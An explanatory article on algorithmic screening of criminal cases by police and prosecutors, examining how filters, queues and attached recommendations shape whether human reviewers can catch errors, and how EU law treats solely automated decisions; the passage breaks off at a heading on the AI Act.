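# Algorithmic gatekeeping and perfunctory human review in criminal case screening

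## How criminal cases are screened and where algorithms enter

Case screening means deciding whether a reported crime or a police file goes forward to investigation, a charge or some other step, or ends there. Police forces and prosecutors have always done it, because they receive more reports than they can pursue. Some now leave part of the work to a screening algorithm, which is any rule or model that selects, ranks or labels cases before a person decides. It can be a points table on paper or a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text).

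Agencies usually name a human reviewer as the safeguard against the algorithm's mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution*, a guide for prosecutors in the Americas, Pizarro Zúñiga (2026) asks whether such nominal oversight protects anyone's rights, given prosecutors' workloads there. The answer depends largely on the stage at which the algorithm is used and which files the reviewer sees.

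### The path of a case

Police learn of most crimes from victims or witnesses and discover some through their own work, such as stop and search. After recording a crime, they decide whether to assign an investigator. A supervisor makes this decision in some forces and a central desk does in others. *Solving Violent Crime* (Olphin, 2015) describes the desk at West Midlands Police in England, where staff checked every report for a suspect, camera footage, a vehicle, a traceable witness or material for forensic examination.

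If the police close the case at this point, no detective looks for the offender. The victim gets only a reference number and perhaps a letter. If the report named a suspect, that person may never hear about it. Police can reopen a closed case, but only if someone brings them a new lead.

When an investigation produces a suspect, the next decision is whether to charge. In England and Wales, the police decide this for less serious offences and the Crown Prosecution Service, the national prosecuting body, decides for more serious ones. Prosecutors apply two tests, according to *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025). There must be enough admissible, reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, and the prosecution must be in the public interest. If the suspect isn't charged, they avoid a trial and the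 victim loses the chance of one. In much of the Americas, only prosecutors may legally make charging decisions, but according to Pizarro Zúñiga, administrative and support staff make many of them in practice.

The remaining branches are bail and diversion. At the bail stage, a court decides whether the defendant waits for trial in custody or at liberty, and the case continues either way. In England and Wales, this is the magistrates' court, where all prosecutions start. The court may mistakenly jail someone who has not been convicted, or release someone who is a danger to a victim or a stranger.

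Diversion deals with a suspect outside court, through a caution, a penalty notice, or a treatment or education programme. The survey *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools Deployed in the Criminal Justice* (2022) describes how Durham Constabulary, a police force in northern England, used a model called HART for this purpose. The force offered a four-month programme to suspects the model rated as medium risk, meaning likely to reoffend but not with serious violence. Those who completed it were not charged. This kind of model sorts people by what they may do next rather than sorting cases by their evidence, as report screening does.

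### Volume, and the points tables of the 1970s

Police in England and Wales recorded about 4.4 million victim-based offences, excluding fraud, in the year to March 2026. By the end of that year, 7.3% had led to a charge or summons and police had closed 40.9% without identifying a suspect, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026). For theft, the share closed without a suspect was 69.4%, and the median time from recording to outcome was seven days, compared with 113 days for rape. These figures do not separate cases that a force screened out at the start from cases it investigated and then gave up, but they do show how many cases police decide and how quickly they decide common ones.

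Selection on this scale happens whether or not anyone writes down a rule. Eck (1983), in *Solving Crimes*, followed about 3,360 burglaries and 320 robberies through three American police agencies. The agencies dropped nearly half of the burglaries for lack of leads right after the patrol officer's first visit. Detectives received the remaining burglaries and all the robberies, and suspended three-quarters of these cases after one more day's work. Eck called this an implicit triage into three groups: cases that cannot be solved with reasonable effort, cases that circumstances have solved before a detective opens the file, and cases that will be solved only if a detective works on them.

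The harm done by wrong closures depends on the size of that last group. Eck found that detectives' follow-up was a major factor in whether police identified and arrested a suspect in the cases that stayed open, so closing the wrong case can lose an arrest. The American research institute RAND (1976) had concluded that solutions depend more on patrol officers, the public and routine processing than on investigative technique, which would mean that a force loses little by closing a doubtful case early. Eck's evidence is stronger on this point because it rests on logs that officers kept of their own actions, while only half of the departments in RAND's postal survey replied.

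Formal rules for the choice are older than machine learning in policing. In 1973 the Stanford Research Institute published a points table for burglary, which Paine (2012), in *Solvability Factors in Dwelling Burglaries in Thames Valley*, reproduces. The researchers compared solved and unsolved cases among 2,000 burglaries in Alameda County, California, and gave each useful piece of information a weight:

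| Information in the first report | Points |
|---|---|
| Name or description of a suspect | 9 |
| Usable fingerprints | 7 |
| Report by a witness | 7 |
| Time of the burglary known to within an hour | 5 |
| Time known to within one to twelve hours | 1 |
| Time known to within twelve to twenty-four hours | 0.3 |
| Police discovered the burglary themselves | 1 |
| Description of a vehicle | 0.1 |

An officer adds up the points. If the total is at or below the threshold of 10, the instruction is to suspend the case; otherwise, it goes to a detective. Fingerprints alone give 7 points, so the case is suspended, but adding a witness raises the total to 14 and sends it to a detective. A suspect's name alone gives only 9 points, so the instruction is to suspend a case that many detectives would want to keep.

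The table correctly predicted the outcome of 67% to 92% of cases in a test on 500 fresh burglaries, depending on the police department. The method was harder to apply to other crimes. Greenberg, Elliot and colleagues (1977), in *Felony Investigation Decision Model*, tried it in Oakland on robbery, rape, armed assault and car theft, hoping to spare investigators the many reports with little chance of success. They could build a usable model only for robbery. In rape and assault cases, whether the victim knew the attacker outweighed everything else, and police mostly caught car thieves in the stolen car.

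Police still use such checklists. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Case Management* policy lists twelve factors for deciding whether a detective should follow up, including a suspect in custody and a suspect whose name is known. The agenda for a meeting of officers from seven countries on supervising investigations, held by the Police Executive Research Forum (2025), an American association of police leaders, also included the use of such "solvability factors". Some checklists have no statistical basis. The West Midlands desk passed a case forward if any single factor was present, and Olphin reports that the force had chosen its factors from officers' experience.

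### Two kinds of error

A screening algorithm can go wrong in two directions. A false negative is a case that it holds back or marks for closure although the case deserved to go forward. A false positive is a case that it passes forward although nothing will come of it. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. (Where a model predicts reoffending, as in bail, a "positive" is a person rated dangerous, so a false positive there falls on the suspect.)

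A detective who works on a false positive loses some hours but notices the error. A false negative denies the victim an investigation, and without one, usually nobody notices the mistake.

A single accuracy figure does not show this difference. Police in Thames Valley solved 10.68% of the burglaries in Paine's data. Olphin points out that a rule that closed every case would have been right 89.32% of the time without solving any burglaries.

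Olphin also gives error rates from Eck's work on screening burglaries, with 6% of solvable cases wrongly screened out and 9% of cases wrongly screened in. However, Eck's own test of the Stanford table found it right in 85% of cases, and 85, 6 and 9 add up to 100, which suggests that all three figures are shares of all burglaries. The 6% would then greatly understate the share of solvable cases lost. For example, if 20 of every 100 burglaries were solvable and 6 of those were screened out, 30% of the solvable cases would be lost.

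### Four arrangements of algorithm and reviewer

Whether a human reviewer can correct these errors depends first on which cases the reviewer sees. Four arrangements are common, and the examples below are invented.

In a *filter*, the reviewer sees only the cases that the algorithm passes. Suppose a force receives 1,000 burglary reports a month. A points table passes 300 of them to a sergeant, who chooses which to give to detectives. The sergeant can reject false positives among the 300 but never sees the other 700, and so cannot correct false negatives, however careful the review.

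In the reverse arrangement, a *check on rejections*, a person reviews only the cases that the algorithm would close. Suppose a prosecutor's office runs software over its shoplifting files. Files that the software rates as strong go straight to the staff who prepare charges, and a prosecutor must approve each proposed closure. That prosecutor can keep open a case that the software underrated, but a weak file that the software rated as strong would have to be stopped by a later check.

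In a *queue*, the algorithm sets the order in which a person reads cases. Suppose a unit receives 200 online reports of harassment a day, the software ranks them by urgency, and two officers read the top 60 before their shift ends. The software has rejected nothing and the officers nominally review every report, but they don't read the other 140 that day. A report ranked 150th may wait until newer reports push it further down. The queue then acts as a filter, with a threshold that depends on how many staff are on duty.

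With an *attached recommendation*, the reviewer sees every case, each with a score or a proposed decision. For example, a magistrate deciding on bail might receive every defendant's file with "high risk" or "low risk" printed on the first page. Because the reviewer sees every case, they have the chance to correct any error. The main obstacle in this arrangement is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output and discount information that contradicts it. A magistrate who has read "high risk" may give less weight to the defendant's steady job and fixed address. Automation bias can also affect reviewers in the other arrangements.

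Real systems mix these forms. For example, a tool that Kent Police used for minor assaults could recommend further investigation, closure or a supervisor's review.

### Agreement and perfunctory review

An override occurs when a reviewer changes what the algorithm proposed. The absence of overrides is harder to interpret. Suppose two sergeants each approve all 100 closures that an algorithm proposes in a week. One opens every report and can send any of them to a detective. This sergeant would have done so for a report with a named suspect, but there was none that week. The other sees a list of reference numbers and scores, cannot open the reports, and has no option except to approve. Their records are identical, but only the first sergeant's agreement is evidence that the closures were sound, because that sergeant would probably have refused a bad one, while the second would have approved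 any list.

Review is perfunctory when someone formally carries it out but it would rarely change the outcome, even where the algorithm is wrong. The second sergeant is the extreme case, a reviewer who could not have disagreed. More often, a reviewer has the file and the authority to disagree but only four minutes per case, and so hardly ever uses either. Pizarro Zúñiga expects this in busy prosecutors' offices, and adds that supervision achieves little unless reviewers have the technical and organisational means to question the tool's output. This argument is based on working conditions, not measurements. Counting overrides would not show whether review is perfunctory, because the count could be low even if reviewers are careful, when the algorithm is good, or because careless reviewers miss a bad algorithm's errors.

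### How widely agencies use such tools

Taka and colleagues searched public sources and interviewed police, lawyers, companies and regulators to map the AI tools in criminal justice in England and Wales. By December 2025 they had found 58 tools. Agencies had deployed 33% of them and trialled another 38%. A tool can serve several stages of a case. Investigation had 43 tools and charging had two, and neither charging tool had gone beyond a trial. Three years earlier, the survey that described HART had found no algorithmic aids in the Crown Prosecution Service's charging decisions.

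The map's 43 tools include face recognition, transcription and others that select nothing, so the figure is not a count of screening algorithms. The map also leaves out points tables, the oldest kind of screening algorithm, because Taka and colleagues counted only systems that learn from data. Their interviews covered seven police forces, and they say more tools may be in use than they know of. They also found strong and growing interest in language models, with trials of tools that summarise documents or extract from a witness statement the points a prosecutor must prove.

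Prosecutors in Europe make little use of AI. The Consultative Council of European Prosecutors' *Thematic study of the CCPE on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) collected answers from 31 countries, not including the United Kingdom. Most reported that prosecutors did not use AI or had taken only early steps. Those who did use it did so mainly for tasks such as legal research, transcription and translation. A few projects come closer to screening. France is testing AI that predicts outcomes in routine road traffic cases, with a prosecutor validating each prediction. Latvia is developing a tool to improve consistency in decisions on petty crime, such as minor theft.

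Germany's constitution requires a human to make prosecutorial decisions, and Slovenian law allows automated processing only if a prosecutor makes the final decision. Neither rule specifies what the prosecutor must read before deciding. German prosecutors do not use AI themselves, but the police may use it to analyse large amounts of data, and the results can end up in the material prosecutors rely on.

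There is no comparable count for the Americas. Pizarro Zúñiga writes that many prosecutors' offices in the region have adopted AI tools without internal rules or national legislation to govern them. The guide describes software that reads a complaint, identifies the type of crime, estimates whether the case is viable and suggests dismissal. It classes any tool that guides such a decision as high risk.

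## How a screening algorithm can leave the reviewer little to decide

Review can become perfunctory even when every reviewer is conscientious. A reviewer may never receive the case, have no time to read it, gain nothing by reading it, or find it much easier to agree than to disagree. Most of these conditions result from the arrangement and threshold the agency chooses before anyone opens a file.

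### What a filter puts out of reach

Call a case viable if it deserves to go forward. A screener's sensitivity is the share of viable cases that it passes. When an algorithm filters the cases and a reviewer then chooses among those that remain, the two sensitivities multiply:

share of viable cases that survive = algorithm's sensitivity × reviewer's sensitivity

The reviewer's sensitivity applies only to the viable cases that the algorithm passes on. It cannot exceed 1, so the share of all viable cases that survive both stages cannot exceed the algorithm's sensitivity.

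Suppose a police force receives 10,000 reports, of which 1,000 are viable. Its filter passes 3,000 reports, including 800 of the viable ones, so the filter's sensitivity is 0.8. A reviewer who recognises 90% of the viable reports that pass the filter keeps 720, and a perfect reviewer would keep all 800. The other 200 viable reports are among the 7,000 that nobody reads, so a second reviewer reading the same 3,000 reports wouldn't find them either.

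Someone would have to read the screened-out files, where on average one in 35 is viable, compared with more than one in four on the passed list. A supervisor with spare time will find many more viable cases by rereading the passed files, and so has a sensible short-term reason never to open the others. But a force that never opens them can't tell whether its filter is losing 200 viable cases or 500. A better filter would make the missed cases even harder to find. If it still passed 3,000 reports but included 950 of the 1,000 viable cases, a reader would have to go through an average of 140 screened-out files to find each one it missed.

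### Minutes per case

Suppose the force has four reviewers, each with 30 hours to read this batch. Together they have 7,200 minutes, or 2.4 minutes for each of the 3,000 reports. Raising the threshold so that only 1,000 reports pass would allow 7.2 minutes per report, but the filter would hold back more viable cases.

Lin, Chohlas-Wood and Goel report in *Guiding Prosecutorial Decisions with an Interpretable Statistical Model* that prosecutors in one large American city take one to two hours to complete a full charging review. At that pace, the four reviewers would finish between 60 and 120 files. Deciding whether to open an investigation takes less work than deciding whether to charge someone, but 2.4 minutes is barely enough to read a witness statement.

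Whether a shorter list is better depends on how much reviewers gain from the extra minutes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models the checking of AI output with a formula from search theory, the mathematics of looking for lost objects. The chance of finding a fault within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/k), where k is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. The chance rises quickly at first and then levels off. The same curve can stand in for a reviewer trying to recognise a viable case. If k is three minutes, and if the 1,000-report list still contains 500 viable cases (both numbers are invented), the four reviewers do as follows:

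| Reports read | Minutes each | Viable cases among them | Share recognised | Viable cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, no filter | 0.72 | 1,000 | 21% | 213 |
| 3,000 passed by the filter | 2.4 | 800 | 55% | 441 |
| 1,000 passed by a stricter filter | 7.2 | 500 | 91% | 455 |

The filter removes 200 viable cases from review, yet the reviewers still find more than twice as many as they would without it. This is the best argument for screening, and it holds whenever reviewers have many files and little time. The choice between the shorter and longer lists is much closer. If the stricter filter kept 450 viable cases instead of 500, the reviewers would find only 409 of them, and the longer list would be better.

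A more accurate algorithm doesn't necessarily make the reviewers' job easier. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, gives the example of an agency that approves applications. If applicants use AI to write three times as many, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half. Using another AI system to do the checking still leaves the process limited by human review, because a person who is accountable for the result must then check that system.

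Each of the four arrangements lets reviewers correct different errors in those 120 hours:

| Arrangement | What the reviewers read | Errors they can correct | Errors they cannot correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 3,000 passed reports, 2.4 minutes each | 2,200 weak cases that the filter passed | 200 viable cases that it held back |
| Check on rejections | 7,000 proposed closures, about 1 minute each | 200 viable cases marked for closure | 2,200 weak cases already sent forward |
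| Queue | Reports from the top of the list until time runs out | Weak cases with a high rank | Viable cases below the point where reading stops |
| Attached recommendation | All 10,000 reports, 43 seconds each | Both kinds, if the reviewer notices them | None in principle |

Only a check on the algorithm's rejections uses all the reading time to look for viable cases that would otherwise be closed. But a reviewer doing this check would be right to agree with the algorithm 34 times out of 35, and it's hard to keep reading carefully when the answer is almost always the same.

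### Whether reading pays

If one recommendation in fifty is wrong and catching it is worth an hour of the reviewer's time, reading a case is worth an average of 72 seconds (an hour divided by fifty). If reading takes longer than that, the reviewer does better to approve the recommendation without reading the case. This limit assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If reviewers catch only half, it falls to 36 seconds. If the algorithm improves until one recommendation in 200 is wrong, even a reviewer who catches every error should spend no more than 18 seconds on each case.

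This reviewer knows exactly how often the algorithm fails and concludes, without any automation bias, that reading isn't worth the time. Lijo's model gives the same result in more detail. If a fault takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to put right when it slips through, checking isn't worth the time once fewer than 0.85% of outputs are faulty. Above that rate, a worker who knows the error rate checks just long enough to bring the share of outputs that go through with a fault down to 0.85%. Improving the AI from 10% faulty to 2% faulty therefore saves checking time but doesn't reduce the number of faults that get through. A worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about twelve minutes per task at first but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra faults.

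The calculation also depends on who is harmed by a mistake. When a force wrongly closes a burglary report, the victim loses an investigation, while the reviewer usually loses nothing. A reviewer who considered only their own time would have no reason to read the report. Professional duty gives reviewers some reason, and an agency can add to it by rewarding them for the errors they find. But Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by the business-school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer. An organisation may then reasonably choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert, or may give up on review and accept occasional failures. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* had already set out a formal model in which more accurate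 AI reduces human effort.

Reviewers are motivated by more than money. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't see whether their corrections changed anything. A redesigned interface made the work more stimulating, but the tutors still doubted that their work mattered. Eight tutors are too few to establish a general rule, but a sergeant who sends a closed report back to detectives and never hears what happened to it is in a similar position.

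*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides some direct evidence that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction is confident. Participants were paid to judge online whether statements were true or false, and they worked less on a statement when the AI gave a confident prediction about it. However, working less made little difference to the quality of their own judgement. Their larger problem was trusting that judgement too much, although they gave the AI's prediction about the right weight. So the incentive argument seems right about the direction of the effect but may exaggerate its size.

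It also assumes that wrong recommendations look like right ones. If all the errors instead fell in a recognisable tenth of the cases, such as reports with a missing statement, one in five recommendations in that tenth would be wrong. A reviewer could then justify spending twelve minutes on each of those cases and none on the rest. Bastani and Cachon's work supports this, since oversight costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail.

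### The cost of disagreeing

In many systems, the reviewer can agree with one click but must write an explanation to disagree. Some agencies also require a supervisor to approve each override. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives the example of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

Suppose explaining a disagreement with the algorithm takes ten minutes. Catching an error worth an hour is then worth only fifty minutes to the reviewer, and the time worth spending on each case falls from 72 seconds to 60. The effect is larger once the reviewer has read a file and has a doubt about it. Disagreeing always takes ten minutes but gains an hour only if the doubt is correct, so it is worthwhile only if the algorithm has at least a one in six chance of being wrong. A reviewer who puts the chance at one in ten clicks to approve,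 and the record shows the same agreement as it would for a case that raised no doubt.

Agencies have reason to demand explanations for overrides, because a reviewer can also override from carelessness or prejudice. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and kept them in jail. A judge who has to explain an override may reconsider it. The problem is requiring reasons only for overrides. An agency could also require a sentence of explanation for a random share of approvals, although writing each one would leave less time for reading. Green treats written reasons as a measure that researchers still need to evaluate, and requiring them could plausibly reduce good overrides as much as bad ones.

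### The case against relying on reviewers

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

One problem is that people can't do what the rules expect of them. A rule against solely automated decisions doesn't change most disputed systems, because a person already makes the final decision. Where no one does, an agency can satisfy the rule by adding someone to approve the output. Green reads the research as showing that giving that person real discretion doesn't solve the problem either, because people are poor at telling good algorithmic output from bad. Police officers in London who watched a live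 face recognition system thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. Studies also found that explaining an algorithm's output could make people trust it more even when it was wrong, and that automation bias persisted after training. Green adds that the task itself is odd, because an agency adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff and then asks the staff to check the predictions.

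The evidence suggests that police defer to algorithms too much and judges override them too much. Both can be true if people cannot tell which outputs are wrong, because they will then accept some bad recommendations and reject some good ones.

The rule's other flaw is that an agency with a reviewer in place can adopt a tool it would otherwise have to defend on its merits, then blame the reviewer if the tool causes harm. Green's example is a man whom Detroit police arrested because of a wrong face recognition match. The detective hadn't chosen the system but could have investigated properly. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and said that face recognition hadn't failed, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

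Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, commercial software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the score at sentencing, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But Green argues that a score that never changes a sentence is useless, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

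Green proposes moving the scrutiny to an earlier stage. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that any human review it relies on works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Hirvonen and Westerling make a related proposal for public administration, arguing that lawmakers should focus on compulsory quality management systems.

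Reviewers do not fail equally everywhere. Green acknowledges an evaluation in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a later review of research on AI and judges, covers several studies with frequent overrides and one in which some judges did better than the algorithm. Where reviewers catch errors, the first flaw largely disappears. Green argues that the second would remain, because even effective reviewers would make it easier for agency leaders and vendors to avoid responsibility for their choice of tool.

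Cutts (2023) argues in *Supervising Automated Decisions*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press collection, that "safeguarding requires gatekeeping". On this view, protecting people depends on deciding which tools officials may use at all, and supervising individual outputs cannot make up for a bad choice.

The argument begins with tools that predict something other than a person's future conduct. Cutts's example is TrueAllele, software that works out whether a suspect's DNA is present in a mixture from several people. Testers can run such a tool on known samples and compare its errors with those of unaided experts, without seeing the code. If the tool makes no more errors than the experts and doesn't concentrate them on particular groups, officials should use it consistently, without correcting its results. If it does worse, they should stop using it, because an official who doesn't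 know which results are wrong can't correct them individually.

Tools that predict what a person will do must meet two further conditions. The prediction may rest only on that person's own past actions, and the person must have had a fair chance to learn that those actions could have this result. According to Cutts, COMPAS fails because its assessments include family background and choice of friends. A judge should therefore give the score no weight, rather than just less weight.

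This distinction also applies to case screening. A points table that counts fingerprints and witnesses predicts whether police can solve a burglary, so by Cutts's argument it only has to pass the accuracy test. Durham's HART model predicted whether a suspect would reoffend, so it would also have to meet the stricter conditions.

Cutts allows few options besides following a good tool and abandoning a bad one. But a tool can be better than its reviewers on average and still be wrong in cases that they can recognise. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives this as a reason to keep the power to override, for instance when the data contain errors or the case is unusual. Suppose a tool gets 10 of 100 cases wrong and a reviewer working alone would get 20 wrong. The reviewer overrides the tool in only four cases, each time because of a document that the tool never received, and is right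 in three of them. Together they make 8 errors, fewer than either would have made alone. If errors in both directions are equally serious, overrides help whenever the reviewer is right in more than half of the cases where the two disagree.

Cutts's argument is strongest when the reviewer sees only what the algorithm saw, as with a list of scores, and weaker when the reviewer can open the file, call the victim or ask the officer what happened.

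### Selection as a way of directing attention

Green and Cutts both focus mainly on officials who receive an algorithm's prediction and must decide what to do with it. An algorithm can also have the more modest role of choosing which files people read first. Reviewers who can't read everything have to choose somehow, and the order in which files arrive is unlikely to be the best guide.

Lin and colleagues designed a scheme of this kind for people arrested for felonies, the more serious crimes. In the city they studied, police could hold someone for 48 weekday hours before a prosecutor decided whether to bring charges, and a weekend could extend this to more than 100 hours. Prosecutors never charged 45% of the roughly 30,000 people arrested between 2012 and 2017. In the cases the researchers analysed, 96% of people who were never charged spent at least 24 hours in jail, and 30% spent at least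 72 hours. Much of the delay came from prosecutors waiting for a final police summary, which mostly repeated earlier reports. In 90% of cases, every other report was available within eight hours of the person's arrival at the jail.

Under the scheme, a clerk or a computer would use those early reports to score the case after eight hours, following a short checklist. Each case starts at 4 points. It loses 1 point for an elderly victim, a gang connection, each drug charge, each assault charge other than domestic violence, and each felony case that prosecutors had filed against the person in the past year. It loses 2 points for each theft charge. Having exactly two charges takes off another 2 points, and having three or more takes off another 4. A single assault charge scores 3, while one theft charge and one drug charge together score −1. A high score means dismissal is likely. Prosecutors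 had dismissed just under 80% of the cases that scored 4.

Each morning, after their normal work, prosecutors would use any spare time to read the highest-scoring cases. If they expected to dismiss a case, the arrested person would go home that evening. The prosecutors would still make the final decision when the police summary arrived, and could have the person arrested again if it contained new evidence.

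Lin and colleagues estimated from past cases that five early reviews a day could cut jail time by up to 35% for people whose cases prosecutors later dismissed. The office handled about 22 felony cases each weekday and thought it could manage five to ten more. The checklist saved about as much jail time as two statistical models that were more complex. Early release seemed unlikely to increase crime. Among otherwise similar people, police rearrested 33% within a year after one night in jail and 32% after two or more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

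The main strength of the design is that people the algorithm doesn't select get the same review, by the same deadline, as they would have had without it. If a low score is wrong, the person misses a chance of early release but loses nothing they already had. In the burglary example, a low score ends the case, so the filter's mistakes do much more harm. Whether a ranking is accurate enough could therefore depend on what happens to the people it scores low.

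Even so, the 35% is an estimate that has not been tested in a trial. It assumes that prosecutors would release every selected person whose case they later dismissed. Lin and colleagues warn that prosecutors might not be able to decide reliably so early, or might release people too quickly because the model had selected them. They also found that women's cases ended in dismissal more often than men's with the same score (73% against 65% at a score of 2), and could not tell whether this reflected real differences between the cases or harsher treatment of men. Early reviews also take time, so in an office where every prosecutor is already overloaded, someone would have to give up other work to do them.

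In *Machines Finding Injustice*, Laqueur and Copus (2020) propose using an algorithm to check decisions after people have made them. They would train a model on a court's past rulings to estimate how likely the court is to grant a given request. The model would leave out factors that should not affect the ruling, such as which judge heard the case, the time of day and whether the judge's football team had won. They call the gap between the estimate and the actual ruling the "degree of error". If the model gives an asylum claim a 0.95 chance of success and the judge grants it, the gap is 0.05 and nobody needs to look again. If the judge refuses it, the gap is 0.95 and the case goes to the top of the list for human review.

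A police force could apply the same method to closures. Suppose a model trained on supervisors' past decisions ranked the 7,000 screened-out reports in the earlier example, and the top 700 contained 100 of the 200 viable cases. Reviewers reading those 700 would find one viable case in every seven files instead of one in 35. These figures are invented, but with a ranking that good, the four reviewers could read the 700 files in about a week, at ten minutes a file.

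The method also avoids the common problem of selective labels. Agencies learn how a case turns out only if they pursue it, so a model that predicts whether police will solve a burglary has little information about the burglaries they never investigated. A model that predicts decisions can be trained on every case, because every case has a decision.

In exchange, Laqueur and Copus have to define an error as a ruling that most judges would reject. Their proposal therefore works best where the main fault is inconsistency, since the model can identify a supervisor who closes far more cases than colleagues do. It works poorly where the whole agency makes the same mistake. If a force has always closed harassment reports too readily, the model will give another wrong closure a low degree of error. A high degree of error can also mislead, because the supervisor may have read something in the file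 that isn't in the data.

The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues offers some evidence from real human decisions that selecting what people review can improve accuracy. The most accurate policy they tested let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people. It did better than either people or the AI alone. Showing people the AI's prediction on the uncertain statements added almost nothing, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing what people looked at. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

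That result depends on the AI being right when it is confident. Agarwal and colleagues could check this because they had the correct answer for every statement, including those that no participant saw. A police force doesn't have the correct answers for the reports it closes, so it can check its algorithm's decisions on them only by investigating a few.

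## What the law counts as human review

A law that restricts automated decisions needs a way to tell when a person has really taken part. Under the European and British rules, a click alone is not enough. But the rules mostly concern what reviewers have the power and information to do, and rarely require evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. Most also protect the person a decision goes against, who in a criminal case is usually the suspect.

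### Solely automated decisions in EU law

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

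The GDPR, including Article 22, does not cover police and prosecutors when they use personal data to investigate or prosecute crime. They come under the Law Enforcement Directive, which member states have written into their own laws. Article 11 of the directive prohibits a solely automated decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affects them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene.

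The wording of Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amending it as part of a wider package on digital law. The digital-rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that amendment. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council settled its position in October 2026 and still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

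Neither Article 22 nor Article 11 defines human involvement. The EU's data protection authorities defined it for the GDPR in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which their successor body later endorsed. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", a phrase that Privacy International's *Submission on profiling guidance* (2017) welcomed in the draft. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* notes the example of employees who rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles. For a review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

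Under the guidelines, an organisation should show human involvement by recording in its data protection impact assessment how far people take part in the decision and at what stage. Because this record describes a procedure, a police force could complete it truthfully before any reviewer had opened a file.

The sergeant in the earlier example, who could only approve a list of closures, would clearly fail this test. The test is harder to apply to a reviewer who could disagree but has only four minutes per case.

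In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the EU looked at what happens in practice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender had turned her down. The agency argued it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

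If police software scores files and prosecutors drop nearly every low-scoring one, the scoring could count as the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA, even though a prosecutor signs each closure. The judgment concerned the GDPR, but Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive also uses the phrase "based solely on automated processing". As with the two sergeants who approved every closure, this pattern alone doesn't prove that the review was perfunctory, because careful reviewers would also agree with an accurate score nearly every time.

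Regulators have an easier task when nobody reviews the decision. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority classed the decisions as fully automated, so it did not have to decide how much review would have been enough. Uber has appealed.

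### Individual review of airline passengers

The Court had described the reviewer's job in more detail in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022. Airlines send booking data to a national unit, whose software compares it with police databases and with risk criteria set in advance. Under the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive, the unit's staff must review every match individually by non-automated means before passing it to the police or another authority. Those authorities may not base a decision that harms the passenger solely on the automated result.

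The Court upheld the directive but set conditions for the review. The unit must give its staff objective criteria for checking whether a match points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the result is discriminatory. It must keep documents that allow others to check whether the processing was lawful. Where the human and automated results differ, the authorities must prefer the human one. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention, partly because staff could not properly review a match if they could not find out why the system made it.

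This is the most demanding of the European tests, and there is some evidence that the review changes outcomes. The Court cited European Commission figures in which individual review found that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 had been wrongly matched. Many of those errors were probably easy to recognise, such as a traveller who shares a name with a wanted person. A sergeant who has to spot a solvable burglary among weak cases has less information to work with.

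### The AI Act
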